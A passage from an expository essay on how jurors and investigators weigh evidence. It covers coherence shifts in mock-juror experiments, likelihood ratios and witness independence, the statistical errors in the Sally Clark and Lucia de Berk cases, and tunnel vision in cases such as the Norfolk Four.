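| Guilty | 0 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.207 | 0.86 |
| Innocent | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.011 | −0.148 | −0.86 |
| Eyewitness | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.181 | 0.63 |
| Matching car | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.071 | 0.63 |
| Alibi | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0004 | −0.036 | −0.63 |
| Clean record | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0004 | −0.036 | −0.63 |

The juror ends up finding the car as convincing as the eyewitness, despite starting with no opinion about it. If the alibi had started at 0.20 instead, the network would have settled just as firmly on innocence. A starting value of 0.02 would have led to the same final values as 0.20, only more slowly. In this model, then, the strength of the final belief does not depend on how large the original advantage was.

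In Simon and Read's formula, the coherence of such a network is the sum, over all links, of each link's weight multiplied by the activations at its two ends. In the example, coherence rises from zero to about 0.36 without any new evidence.

The model's weakness is that its builder chooses the nodes and links. Holyoak and Simon present their simulation only as proof that such a process can produce the pattern they observed. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* offers some support from jurors' stories. When ECHO was given stories from Pennington and Hastie's participants, it reached the same verdicts as the participants. Adding links to the inconsistent trial testimony made two jurors' stories more coherent, even though their verdicts were very different.

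Simon and Read think the same process underlies much of human reasoning and usually serves people well. For example, it lets a reader make out a smudged word, because the possible words help to identify the letters. They think it causes errors when something irrelevant or overweighted dominates the network. They use it to explain hindsight bias, the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities seem better, and confirmation bias, which also affects detectives.

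### Standards of proof and the strength of evidence

If jurors can become confident about balanced evidence, they might feel sure beyond reasonable doubt when the evidence does not justify it. Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, tested whether larger coherence shifts cancel out a stricter standard of proof. They gave mock jurors American model instructions for either proof beyond reasonable doubt or the usual civil standard, under which a claim only has to be more likely than not. Jurors convicted less often under the stricter standard, and coherence shifts did not cancel out this effect.

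The mock jurors were much worse at using probative value, which is how strongly an item of evidence supports a conclusion. Glöckner and Engel drastically changed the probabilities stated in the evidence while keeping the other facts the same, and conviction rates stayed the same. They suggest that people know eyewitnesses can be wrong but may not distinguish between a witness who is 80% sure and one who is 99% sure, because they have nothing to compare the figures with.

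Coherence shifts do not always favour the prosecution. In *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, an earlier version of this work, Engel and Glöckner (2008) reported fewer convictions than they expected under both standards. In the later theft studies by Engel and colleagues, a formal calculation put the probability of guilt above 99.9%, but participants' average estimates were between about 50% and 70%.

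### Early leanings and late evidence

*Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments* (Engel et al., 2020) reports two studies, with 221 and 332 participants, in which the side that went last had an advantage. If a leaning changes how people see later evidence, the advantage should go to the side that goes first. In the larger study, compared with when the evidence was mixed, participants convicted about 10 percentage points less often when the evidence for innocence came last and almost 15 points more often when the evidence for guilt came last.

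The researchers also asked some participants for a provisional verdict halfway through. About 60% leaned towards guilt after seeing only incriminating evidence, compared with 12% after seeing only exculpatory evidence. By the end, both groups had more than corrected for their early leanings. Those who saw the incriminating evidence first put the probability of guilt at 53% on average, while those who saw the exculpatory evidence first put it at 64%. The coherence shift was about the same size in either order.

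Engel and colleagues point out that coherence-based reasoning could produce either result, since an early interpretation might affect how people read later evidence, or the latest evidence might attract more attention. Because the theory allows both outcomes, a court cannot use it to decide which side should speak last. The Polish study and Qiao and Lagnado's experiments do not settle the matter either, because their results differ.

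### Attempts to reduce the shift

In the earlier experiments, each argument always favoured the same side, so a juror who cared greatly about motive might simply have followed the side with the better argument on motive. For the doctoral dissertation *It Must Have Been Him*, Carbone (2015) gave 306 mock jurors a criminal case and randomly varied both the order of the evidence and whether each item pointed to guilt or innocence. The jurors' ratings still shifted towards their early leanings, which also affected how they read ambiguous evidence that came later. Their general attitudes towards prosecution and defence predicted the direction and size of the shift.

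Carbone told some jurors in advance that they would have to justify their decision. He expected this to increase the shift, because people who want to appear competent might avoid looking undecided. He asked others to play devil's advocate by looking for flaws in each item as they read it, which he expected to reduce the shift. Neither instruction changed the size of the shift. Simon, however, had reported in 2004 that asking people to consider that the other side might be right cut the shift by about half. Simon's participants considered the opposing case as a whole, shortly before deciding. Carbone's jurors criticised the items one by one, including those that went against their own leaning, which may have given them more reasons to dismiss those items.

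In another study, Carbone found no coherence shift among practising public defenders. Experience may protect them from it, but they also have a fixed role and approach cases with plea bargaining in mind, so the result cannot be applied directly to jurors or judges. A third study tested whether the shift was smaller when jurors heard the defence immediately after the prosecution rather than after a delay. It was slightly smaller, but only among jurors who acquitted, and the difference was not statistically significant. None of these methods is ready for use in court.

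### When is it right to revise the evidence?

Some revision is rational. If fingerprints put the defendant at the scene, a juror should become more doubtful of his alibi. In the Quest case, students who thought Smith's message was true had good reason to blame the managers for the collapse.

Holyoak and Simon tried to separate relevant from irrelevant influences by varying Smith's character. Half of 64 students read that he had a history of honest criticism of companies, and half that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. In the first group 28% found for Quest, compared with 78% in the second. The groups also differed clearly in their ratings of whether the message was true, what caused the collapse and whether Smith had broken the company rule. Some of this difference was reasonable, because an honest man's warning is more likely to be true. On internet regulation and the newspaper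 comparison, where his character should not matter, the differences were not statistically significant. Their statistical analysis favoured an indirect influence through the verdict over a direct effect of Smith's credibility, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that a leaning spreads irrationally to other judgments.

Simon and Read describe a clearer case, in which participants judged whether a student had cheated in an exam. Half of them also read that a drunk driver had killed her brother, which had no bearing on whether she cheated. In the researchers' simulation, sympathy for her raised the activation of the facts that favoured her, and the simulated values correlated at 0.68 with participants' average ratings.

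Simon and Read propose that people should change their view of an item of evidence only for logically relevant reasons, and should reason from evidence to conclusion, never backwards. But some revisions that depend on the conclusion are legitimate. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and an identification and a matching car are each three times as probable if the defendant is guilty. The identification alone raises the probability of guilt to 75%, and the car then raises it to 90%. The probability that the witness picked the right man also rises from 75% to 90%, as it should. It would be a mistake to decide that the identification must therefore have been stronger evidence, say six times as probable if the defendant is guilty, and to recalculate. The probability of guilt would rise to about 95% with no new information, because the car would have counted twice.

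To check for this circular support, a juror can imagine that the question of guilt is already settled and ask whether one item still bears on the other. A broken street lamp is a reason to reconsider the strength of the identification because it affects how well the witness could see, but a matching car is not. It also helps to have someone rate each item without knowing the rest of the case. If the juror's rating is higher, the juror should be able to explain the difference without mentioning the defendant's guilt.

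The wording of the questions therefore affects how to interpret a coherence shift. Several questions in the Quest case asked whether a claim was true, so some of the change may have been sensible updating. Engel and colleagues asked how far an item, such as the identification, made guilt likely, which is closer to asking how strong the evidence is. Shifts in those answers are harder to justify, and they were smaller in these studies.

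## Working out what agreement among the evidence is worth

The identification and the matching car in the last example raised the probability of guilt to 90% because each supported it independently. If the witness had picked out the defendant only after seeing his car, the two items would have agreed just as well, but the identification would have added little. A fact-finder therefore has to know how the agreement came about to work out what it is worth.

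### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 100 on guilt mean a probability of 1 in 101, or about 1%. The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence is its probability if the suspect is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the rule for combining them:

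posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are those before the fact-finder considers the item, and the posterior odds are those afterwards.

Suppose the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 100 and two witnesses name the suspect. Each is ten times as likely to name him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The first witness raises the odds to 10 to 100, a probability of about 9%. If the second is independent, he raises them to 100 to 100, or 50%. But if the second only repeats the first, multiplying by ten again would count the first witness twice. The second would have named the suspect whether or not the suspect was guilty, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at about 9%.

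The independence needed here is conditional independence, which means that if we already knew whether the suspect was guilty, learning what one witness said would not help us predict what the other would say. Independent witnesses will still often agree, because they saw the same events.

Courts rarely know for certain whether one witness influenced another, but even a small chance of influence matters. Suppose each witness, uninfluenced by the other, would have an 80% chance of naming the suspect if he were guilty and an 8% chance if he were innocent, so the ratio is again 10. The table shows the probability of guilt after both have named him.

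| Chance that the second witness copied the first | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 9% |

If there is a 10% chance that the second witness copies the first, he names a guilty suspect with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and an innocent one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.172. His likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 4.8, mainly because he is now more than twice as likely to repeat a false accusation.

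Evidence can also lose its independence without copying. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder in which one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but the witnesses may have agreed on the story beforehand, or all three may have seen only the jacket and two may have inferred the rest. In both cases the three reports amount to only one observation. The Rupp confessions lost their independence when officers passed details between the suspects, and a confession can affect later witnesses and forensic examiners in a similar way.

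### Agreement between weak witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses can establish a fact if they independently tell the same story. A witness who is wrong could tell any of many false stories, so two such witnesses would seldom tell the same one. Two people who each pick a name at random from a list of six will agree one time in six, but with a list of a hundred they will agree only one time in a hundred. Agreement on something specific is therefore stronger evidence, provided the witnesses are independent.

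Lewis also thought that each witness needed some initial credibility. The philosopher Laurence BonJour held instead that sufficient agreement between independent witnesses would be enough without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes proofs by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson that Lewis was right, at least if independence means conditional independence. A witness who is as likely to name an innocent suspect as a guilty one has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of ones still gives 1. Agreement between such witnesses may be surprising, but it is just as likely if the suspect is innocent as if the suspect is guilty.

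Huemer now rejects the definitions of independence and worthlessness that he used in his proof. He has shown that agreement can support a claim under his revised definitions, but not that it must. The dispute has limited importance in court because a fact-finder seldom knows that a witness's testimony is worthless. If there is a fair chance that the witness saw what happened, and no particular reason to expect a lie, the testimony already has some credibility.

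### Why detail convinces

Jurors prefer complete stories, but each detail is another thing that could be false. If a prosecution story has five elements, each 90% probable and independent of the others, the whole story has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Elements of a real story usually support one another, so the probability falls less than this. But adding an element can never make the whole story more probable if the evidence stays the same.

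The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a detective story, retold in Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002), to argue that coherence can grow while probability falls. A detective has a motive and several credible witnesses against a Mr Dunnit, but another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The story is now much more coherent, but the extra claim makes it less probable as a whole.

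Klein and Warfield's argument leaves out the detective's new evidence. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed that a longer story can be more probable than the shorter one was before, if the calculation includes the report that supplied the added detail. Evidence of a twin from an independent source, such as a birth register, could therefore make the whole case against Dunnit more likely, whereas merely imagining a twin to explain away the alibi could not.

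Multiplying probabilities also creates a difficulty for legal rules that evidence scholars call the conjunction problem. Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, give the example of a negligence claim with three elements: the defendant breached a duty, the breach caused the accident, and the claimant suffered damage. If the claimant proves each element to 60%, each is more likely than not, but the probability of all three is only 21.6% if they are independent. A jury that judges each element separately will then uphold a claim that is probably false, while a jury that judges the claim as a whole will reject a claimant who has proved every element. The problem is milder in criminal cases, where three independent elements proved to 95% each have a combined probability of about 86%.

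Schwartz and Sober argue that the paradox comes from assuming that proof of each element is enough to win. If that proof is necessary but not enough, the jury can also ask whether the whole claim meets the standard. Schwartz and Sober find nothing in logic or most jury instructions that forbids this. A claim with more elements may then need stronger proof of each. That seems right for a criminal charge, because a defendant is not guilty if any element is false.

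### Why coherence does not guarantee truth

Bovens and Hartmann in 2003 and Olsson in 2005 proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, as Lewis required. In both proofs, coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report, not on who they are.

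Olsson's proof concerns two independent witnesses who make the same statement. Schubert and Olsson (2013) explain in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* that each witness either always tells the truth or chooses at random, and that both have the same chance of being reliable. Suppose that chance is 10%, and both witnesses pick the same man from a line-up in which one person is guilty and everyone is equally likely beforehand to be the culprit. The probability that the man is guilty is 60% with two people in the line-up, 36% with six, and 60% again with a hundred.

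The man in the smallest line-up was already 50% likely to be guilty, and two people who were guessing would be very unlikely to both choose him from the largest. The line-up of six has neither advantage to the same degree. Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure gives a higher score to more specific agreement, so the score rises steadily from the smallest line-up to the largest, while the probability of guilt falls and then recovers. A measure that scored the line-ups in the opposite order would fail too. Olsson proved that every measure has such a counterexample, except those that give all cases of this kind the same score.

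An obvious objection is that the three line-ups have different prior probabilities. Bovens and Hartmann's proof avoids this by comparing two stories with equal prior probability and equally reliable witnesses. Each story consists of three claims, each reported by one independent witness. The invented figures below follow Bovens and Hartmann's formula. A strong witness is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a weak one is twice as likely.

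| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true, before any reports | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one claim false | 30% | 10% |
| Exactly two claims false | 0% | 80% |
| All three claims false | 60% | 0% |
| All three true, after three strong witnesses | 77% | 85% |
| All three true, after three weak witnesses | 31% | 29% |

Strong witnesses seldom make more than one mistake between them, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false. Story B does better with these witnesses because it was less likely from the start to have exactly one false claim. With weak witnesses, two or three mistakes become a serious possibility, and story A does slightly better. Any measure that ranks the stories by content alone will therefore be wrong for either strong or weak witnesses.

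These theorems rule out a guarantee that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, but coherence may still be a useful guide. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, more coherent sets of reports were usually more likely to be true under almost all the established measures of coherence. Schubert and Olsson argue that agreement is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable than that their story is true. They prove this for some simple situations, although Schubert has shown that it does not hold for every set of reports. Some philosophers question the premises of the original theorems, particularly what should count as "other things being equal". None of this work helps in assessing witnesses who have talked to each other.

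### Three views of legal proof

Legal scholars disagree about whether fact-finders should reason with probabilities. Bayesians think they should, and that they should convict only if the final probability of guilt is high enough. This view has the clearest rules for combining evidence, but it remains a minority position. Critics ask where the numbers would come from. For example, nobody has counted how often a family that has killed a man reports him missing, so any likelihood ratio for such a report would be partly a guess.

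Bayesians reply that the numbers are degrees of belief based on the evidence, and that a fact-finder can use ranges when exact figures would be falsely precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal probabilism also defends the theory as a way to catch mistakes in reasoning. A court doesn't need exact ratios to see that a repeated statement should not count twice. Purely statistical evidence is a harder problem for the theory, because it can make guilt very probable without seeming to justify a conviction.

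Allen and Pardo's theory of relative plausibility avoids these numbers by comparing the two sides' explanations. To meet the standard of proof, one side's explanation has to be sufficiently more plausible than the other's. Plausibility includes coherence, simplicity, coverage of the evidence and fit with background knowledge. Jurors appear to do something close to this, although Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, objects that Allen and Pardo make an empirical claim without testable hypotheses or data.

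The more serious danger is that the best available explanation may still be a bad one. If the prosecution's story has a probability of 18% and the defence's 2%, the first is nine times as probable, but both are probably false. In the Rupp trial, neither side could offer the story of the car in the Danube. Tuzet (2019), in *Abduction, IBE and standards of proof*, answers that the fact-finder must also ask whether the best explanation meets the criminal standard. This protects the defendant, but it requires judging how good the explanation is in itself, which cannot be determined by comparing it with one rival.

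Schwartz and Sober object that relative plausibility also faces the conjunction problem. A whole explanation still consists of several claims, so if plausibility behaves like probability, it falls as claims are added. If plausibility follows other rules, Allen and Pardo need to say what those rules are.

*Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* (Lazic, 2026) treats the two theories as compatible. Relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability provides a method for doing it consistently. Lazic relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any numerical scale of plausibility meeting certain consistency requirements must follow the rules of probability. One requirement is that the order in which someone considers the evidence should not affect the result. Relative plausibility then amounts to posterior odds. This works as an account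 of how people ought to reason, but the order effects in earlier experiments suggest that fact-finders don't always meet the requirements. Lazic also expects the defence to offer a specific alternative rather than a bare denial, which many innocent defendants cannot do.

The Dutch psychologists and lawyers Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag developed a third approach in *Anchored Narratives* (1993). They drew on the story model but wanted to stop a good story from winning on little evidence. They therefore required each important part of the story to be anchored, meaning that a piece of evidence connects it to a generalisation about the world that is safe to accept. A witness's testimony, for example, supports the claim that the defendant was in the street only if people can usually recognise a face at that distance and in that light. In the Rupp case, the anchor was the belief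 that people do not confess to killings they did not commit, which proved unsafe.

Almost every such generalisation has exceptions, and the theory provides no formula for deciding when one is safe enough or how much support several imperfect anchors provide together. Its defenders can reply that people can at least challenge a generalisation once it is explicit. The original theory also concentrated on whether one story was well anchored, so a false story could be accepted because nobody had compared it with another. Mackor and van Koppen address this in *The Scenario Theory about Evidence in Criminal Law* with a later Dutch version, in which people must construct and compare competing scenarios. Investigators and courts would find this easier than assigning probabilities to a whole case file, but they still need to check whether several items of evidence come from one source.

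### Sally Clark's two sons

Qiao and Lagnado loosely based their experiment on the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose murder convictions an appeal court later overturned. Her two infant sons had died in 1996 and 1998. At her 1999 trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of a sudden unexplained infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. Squaring is valid only if the first death has no bearing on the risk of a second, but genetic or environmental causes could affect both children. If one death raised the chance of another to 1 in 100, the chance of both would be about 1 in 850,000.

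Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Two murders by the same mother are also extremely rare, so the court needed to compare the probabilities of the two explanations. The deaths alone were no reason to favor either explanation, since both account for them equally well.

### The coincidences in Lucia de Berk's case

Lucia de Berk was a Dutch paediatric nurse. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), hospital gossip about her difficult childhood and striking personality had gone on for months when a child in her care died suddenly. Hospital officials then decided that eight earlier deaths or resuscitations on her shifts were suspicious too. Investigators added more incidents from other hospitals where she had worked. In 2003 a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders, and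 in 2004 the appeal court raised this to seven murders and three attempted murders.

At the first trial, the criminologist Henk Elffers put the probability that so many incidents would fall on her shifts by chance at 1 in 342 million. He got this number by multiplying three p-values, each from a separate set of duty rosters. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. The product of several p-values is not itself a p-value. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of twenty wards would have a product of about 1 in a million. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent p-values, gives roughly 1 in 1.6 million for Elffers' three.

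The assumptions behind the three values mattered far more. According to *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, Elffers assumed every nurse had the same chance of an incident on any shift. But full-time nurses work many mornings, when most deaths occur, and a conscientious nurse may discover a death that a colleague would have left for the next shift. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, allowed for differences between nurses and obtained a probability of 1 in 49 from the same data. Green and colleagues say it may have been as high as 1 in 25.

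None of these figures is the probability that de Berk was innocent. Treating one as that probability is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Nurses who murder patients are so rare that Green and colleagues put the prior odds for any one nurse at around one in millions. If the prior odds were 1 to 5 million, evidence a million times more probable under murder than under chance would raise them to only 1 to 5. A cluster with a 1 in 49 probability under chance is at most 49 times as probable under murder. It might justify an investigation, but a conviction would need strong separate evidence. Investigators found such evidence against Harold Shipman, the English doctor convicted of 15 murders in 2000, in altered wills and false medical records.

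The Dutch appeal judges said that statistical calculation had "no part at all" in their verdict and that they relied on medical evidence. But *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts had classified incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because de Berk was there. The number of suspicious deaths then made her presence look sinister, so the medical opinions and the shift pattern were not independent, even though they came from different people.

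The judges then treated two poisonings as proved and accepted weaker evidence for the other incidents, an approach Dutch lawyers call *schakelbewijs*, or chain evidence. This can be reasonable, since a nurse who has poisoned one patient is far more likely than other nurses to have poisoned a second. But any doubt about the first poisoning must carry over to the later ones. Suppose the first is 80% certain, and a second death is 90% likely to be murder if the first was, but only 5% likely otherwise. The probability that the second was murder is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. A court that treats the first poisoning as settled will put that probability at 90% and repeat the error for every later death.

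In de Berk's case, the toxicological evidence for the first links was weak. Later medical evidence undermined it, which left little to support the other convictions, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

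## Choosing a suspect and keeping alternatives open

A court can weigh only the evidence that investigators have collected, and what they collect depends on whom they suspect. At the start of a case, a detective usually has several hypotheses about what happened. New evidence should make some of them less likely, and the detective should keep testing the rest until only one is still credible. This fails if the detective never thought of the true explanation. In the Rupp case, for instance, the officer in charge did not consider an accident. In an experiment by the police researchers Ivar Fahsing and Karl Ask (2017), recruits who read about an ambiguous disappearance strongly favoured explanations involving a crime.

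When a crime has clearly taken place and nobody knows the culprit, police may have too many candidates. The criminologist Rossmo (2021) explains in *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation* that they then have to collect, rank and assess possible suspects. Police solve most crimes with information from the public, so an early tip can determine whom they examine first.

### How the search narrows

*Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) describes a mock police file that shows how this happens. Someone has shot a wealthy man at home. The early reports point to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had fired months earlier. Briggs has a minor criminal record and no alibi, and a shop clerk hesitantly identifies him as the man who bought cigarettes three blocks away, fifteen minutes before the shooting. Police then find an unregistered gun of the right calibre in his flat.

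Later reports weaken the case. The shooting probably happened an hour later than police had thought, so the cigarettes matter less and some other people's alibis no longer hold. The victim's nephew has a gambling problem and stands to inherit half the fortune. There is cocaine in the victim's bedroom, and a man who looks nothing like Briggs has tried to pawn goods similar to those missing from the house.

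Psychologists distinguish several ways a detective could go wrong here. Confirmation bias is looking for evidence that fits a favoured hypothesis and reading ambiguous evidence as supporting it. A detective with this bias might search Briggs's flat again but not look into the nephew's debts. Belief perseverance is keeping a belief after the reason for it has gone. The detective might remain just as sure that Briggs is guilty when the cigarettes no longer place him near the shooting at the right time. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it, or think they do. After charging Briggs, the detective may feel that the evidence pointed to Briggs from the start.

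Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. It can affect a detective who has private doubts, since releasing Briggs would mean admitting that weeks of work and a public arrest were a mistake. O'Brien cites a study in which administrators were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their own jobs were at risk. Listing other suspects may correct a one-sided search, but it will do little to help a detective who is afraid to back down.

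In related experiments, O'Brien and the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth asked some readers of a police file to name a suspect halfway through. Nearly all of them named the obvious man, and they still tended to suspect him after a stronger candidate had emerged, according to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Writing down a name was enough to make them more inclined to confirm his guilt than readers who had not named anyone.

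### Pressure to build a case

Lawyers use the broader term "tunnel vision" for focusing on one suspect and seeking or interpreting evidence to confirm that choice. According to Innocence Canada's *Tunnel Vision*, a Canadian public inquiry into the wrongful conviction of Guy Paul Morin described it as a "single-minded and overly narrow focus" on one theory. *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (Findley and Scott, 2006) found it in almost all of the more than 170 American DNA exonerations of the preceding 15 years.

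Findley and Scott attribute tunnel vision to the legal system as well as to ordinary habits of thought. Adversarial roles push people to pursue a suspect too soon or too zealously, and some legal rules and training even demand tunnel vision. One rule they want to reform excludes evidence against an alternative suspect unless it directly connects that person with the crime. Under this rule, a defendant may be unable to tell the jury about a lead the police never followed.

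O'Brien explains that American prosecutors are under pressure to win. Voters elect most chief prosecutors and often want them to be tough on crime. Most defendants are presumably guilty, so the risk of charging an innocent person can seem remote compared with the constant risk of losing at trial. To win, a prosecutor has to persuade others that the suspect is guilty.

To test how this affects judgment, O'Brien gave the Briggs file to 123 students. She told one group that other participants would rate how persuasively the group's members argued for their conclusions. A second group expected an interview about whether they had used the right procedures, a third expected its answers to be compared with the real verdict, and a control group had no such goal. Halfway through, everyone named a suspect. At the end, they chose the three most promising of 25 possible next steps, eight of which concerned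 Briggs.

The students who expected to persuade others picked more steps aimed at Briggs than the control group did, and read ambiguous evidence as more consistent with his guilt. Their general opinions also moved towards the case against him, as in the coherence shifts described earlier. A second experiment, with 96 paid participants, found the same pattern on fewer measures, although nobody had to name a suspect. Holding participants accountable for their procedures or for reaching the right answer had no effect in either experiment. O'Brien warns against concluding that such accountability is useless, because her participants had no training in good procedure and may not have felt that much was at stake. Unlike these participants, prosecutors have charged a real person and so have more to defend.

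### Different standards for welcome evidence

Police officers show similar tendencies. Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag gave experienced Swedish investigators a homicide case that suggested a suspect's guilt but left room for another explanation. The investigators rated later evidence as more credible and reliable when it fitted the suspect's guilt. Under time pressure, they were more likely to keep their first belief. In one of these experiments, Ask has said, officers who had heard about threats over the phone thought the woman in the case had locked a door to keep the killer out, while officers who had heard that she was jealous thought the locked door showed that she was the killer. Åbo Akademi, a Finnish university, reports that Ask cautions that such experiments do not fully match real police work.

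In *The ‘elasticity’ of criminal evidence*, Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008) had police recruits assess evidence that either supported or contradicted the suspect's guilt. When a witness's statement contradicted their theory, recruits objected that ten metres was too far for a reliable identification. When it supported the theory, they said that anyone ought to be able to see what a person looks like from ten metres. The researchers call evidence elastic if its apparent reliability changes easily in this way. Witness statements were more elastic than DNA. *Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence* (Ask, Reinhard and colleagues, 2011) found a similar difference among law students.

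The bias may be stronger toward guilt than toward innocence. In another experiment, by Tamara Marksteiner and colleagues, police trainees who initially believed in guilt rated incriminating evidence as more reliable than exonerating evidence, but those who initially believed in innocence rated the two kinds alike. Steve Charman and colleagues (2017) gave officers an initial item of evidence that pointed to guilt, pointed to innocence or was neutral, followed by several ambiguous items. Even the officers who first saw exonerating evidence became more convinced of guilt as they read the ambiguous items. A weak alibi, a vague composite sketch and an informant's tip can together make almost anyone look suspicious, particularly if a detective collects such evidence about only one person.

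### The Norfolk Four

In July 1997 someone raped and murdered Michelle Moore-Bosko in her flat in Norfolk, Virginia. A friend of hers told detectives that Moore-Bosko's neighbour Danial Williams, a sailor, had been obsessed with her. Williams went to the police station without realising he was a suspect, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Framed*, a teaching text from the University of Texas. He confessed after officers told him he had failed a polygraph test that he had passed, invented a witness who had seen him in the flat, and threatened him with the death penalty.

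The theory should have seemed less likely almost immediately. Williams had described beating the victim, but the autopsy showed that the killer had strangled and stabbed her. Detectives questioned him again and got an account that fit the autopsy better. In December, DNA tests showed that the semen at the scene was not his. Police decided that he must have had an accomplice and turned to his roommate, Joseph Dick, who at first said he had been on duty aboard his ship. Dick then confessed too, and when DNA tests also excluded him, police looked for a third man.

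| Men whom DNA excluded | Men whom police added next |
|---|---|
| Danial Williams | Joseph Dick |
| Joseph Dick | Eric Wilson |
| Eric Wilson | Derek Tice, then Richard Pauley and Geoffrey Farris |
| Tice, Pauley and Farris | John Danser |

Suppose a detective, relying on the first confession, had thought it 95% likely that Williams acted alone, 1% likely that he had an accomplice and 4% likely that he was innocent. These figures are invented, but the estimate for an accomplice should be low because nothing in the small, tidy flat suggested a group attack. The first DNA result practically ruled out Williams as the sole attacker. The result was certain if he was innocent, but if he had an accomplice, there was perhaps an even chance that the semen would come only from the other man. The probability of his guilt should therefore have fallen from 96% to about 11%. Police instead moved, in effect,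 nearly all of their original confidence to the accomplice theory, which they had no earlier reason to believe.

The later exclusions should have counted against the theory as well. By the end of 1998 it required seven attackers who had not left the semen and an eighth who had. If each of the seven had an independent, even chance of leaving no semen, the chance that none of them left any would be 1 in 128. Four of the seven had confessed, which may explain why police were reluctant to abandon the theory. But police had approached each new suspect because the theory required another man, so his confession did not independently support it.

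Early in 1999 Omar Ballard, a prisoner convicted of other attacks on women, admitted the murder in a letter. His DNA matched, and he said that he had acted alone. Ballard knew the couple and had attacked another woman in the same housing complex two weeks before the murder. The prosecution still kept to the group theory and added him to it. Williams, Dick and Tice received life sentences and Wilson eight and a half years. Virginia's governor pardoned all four in 2017. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against the three other men, who had never confessed.

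### Crimes by the real culprits

Ballard raped a teenage girl about ten days after the murder, while Williams was in custody. When investigators concentrate on the wrong person, the real offender often commits more crimes. Norris and colleagues (2020), in *The criminal costs of wrongful convictions*, identified 109 true perpetrators in DNA exoneration cases and found that 102 of them had committed further crimes. They counted 337 further offences, including 43 related to homicide and 94 sex offences. From this they estimated that one year's wrong-person convictions may lead to more than 41,000 additional crimes. The estimate is much less certain than the count, because it depends on how many innocent people courts convict and on whether the culprits in other cases resemble those in DNA cases, which mostly involve rape or murder.

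In the early 1990s Justin Albert Johnson abducted, raped and murdered two young children in Brooksville, Mississippi, a town of fewer than 2,000 people. Police briefly suspected him in both cases, according to the Innocence Project (2017). But they pursued Levon Brooks for the first crime, which left Johnson free to commit the second, and they then pursued Kennedy Brewer for that one. Courts convicted both men.

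### Is tunnel vision only visible afterwards?

For *Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures*, Rossmo and Pollock (2018) selected 50 well-documented failures from 275 candidates. Forty-three of the 50 were wrongful convictions. For each case, two researchers, at least one of them an experienced major-crime investigator, identified the causes and mapped how they led to one another. The cases had an average of 7.3 causes each. Confirmation bias appeared in 37 cases and tunnel vision in 24, with both present in 20. In a common pattern, a shocking crime attracted publicity, and detectives settled on a suspect too early and then misjudged the evidence. Investigators failed to assess the reliability of evidence properly in 92% of the cases and failed to collect all the relevant evidence in 58%.

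Brent Snook and Richard Cullen object to blaming failed investigations on tunnel vision. Police cannot investigate every possible suspect and collect evidence for and against each one, so they have to limit the search. Concentrating on one promising suspect solves the case efficiently when the detective is right, but people call the same behaviour tunnel vision if the suspect turns out to be innocent. Snook and Cullen also complain that researchers have never defined the term well enough to study it. Searching more widely can also slow an investigation. One British murder investigation lost time because a public appeal brought in many false leads.

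The objection is serious for Rossmo and Pollock's figures, because they looked for causes already knowing that every investigation had failed. They concede that researchers rarely study successful investigations, so nobody knows how many correct convictions also began with a hasty choice of suspect. They also agree that tunnel vision is a vague term and that confirmation bias is easier to identify.

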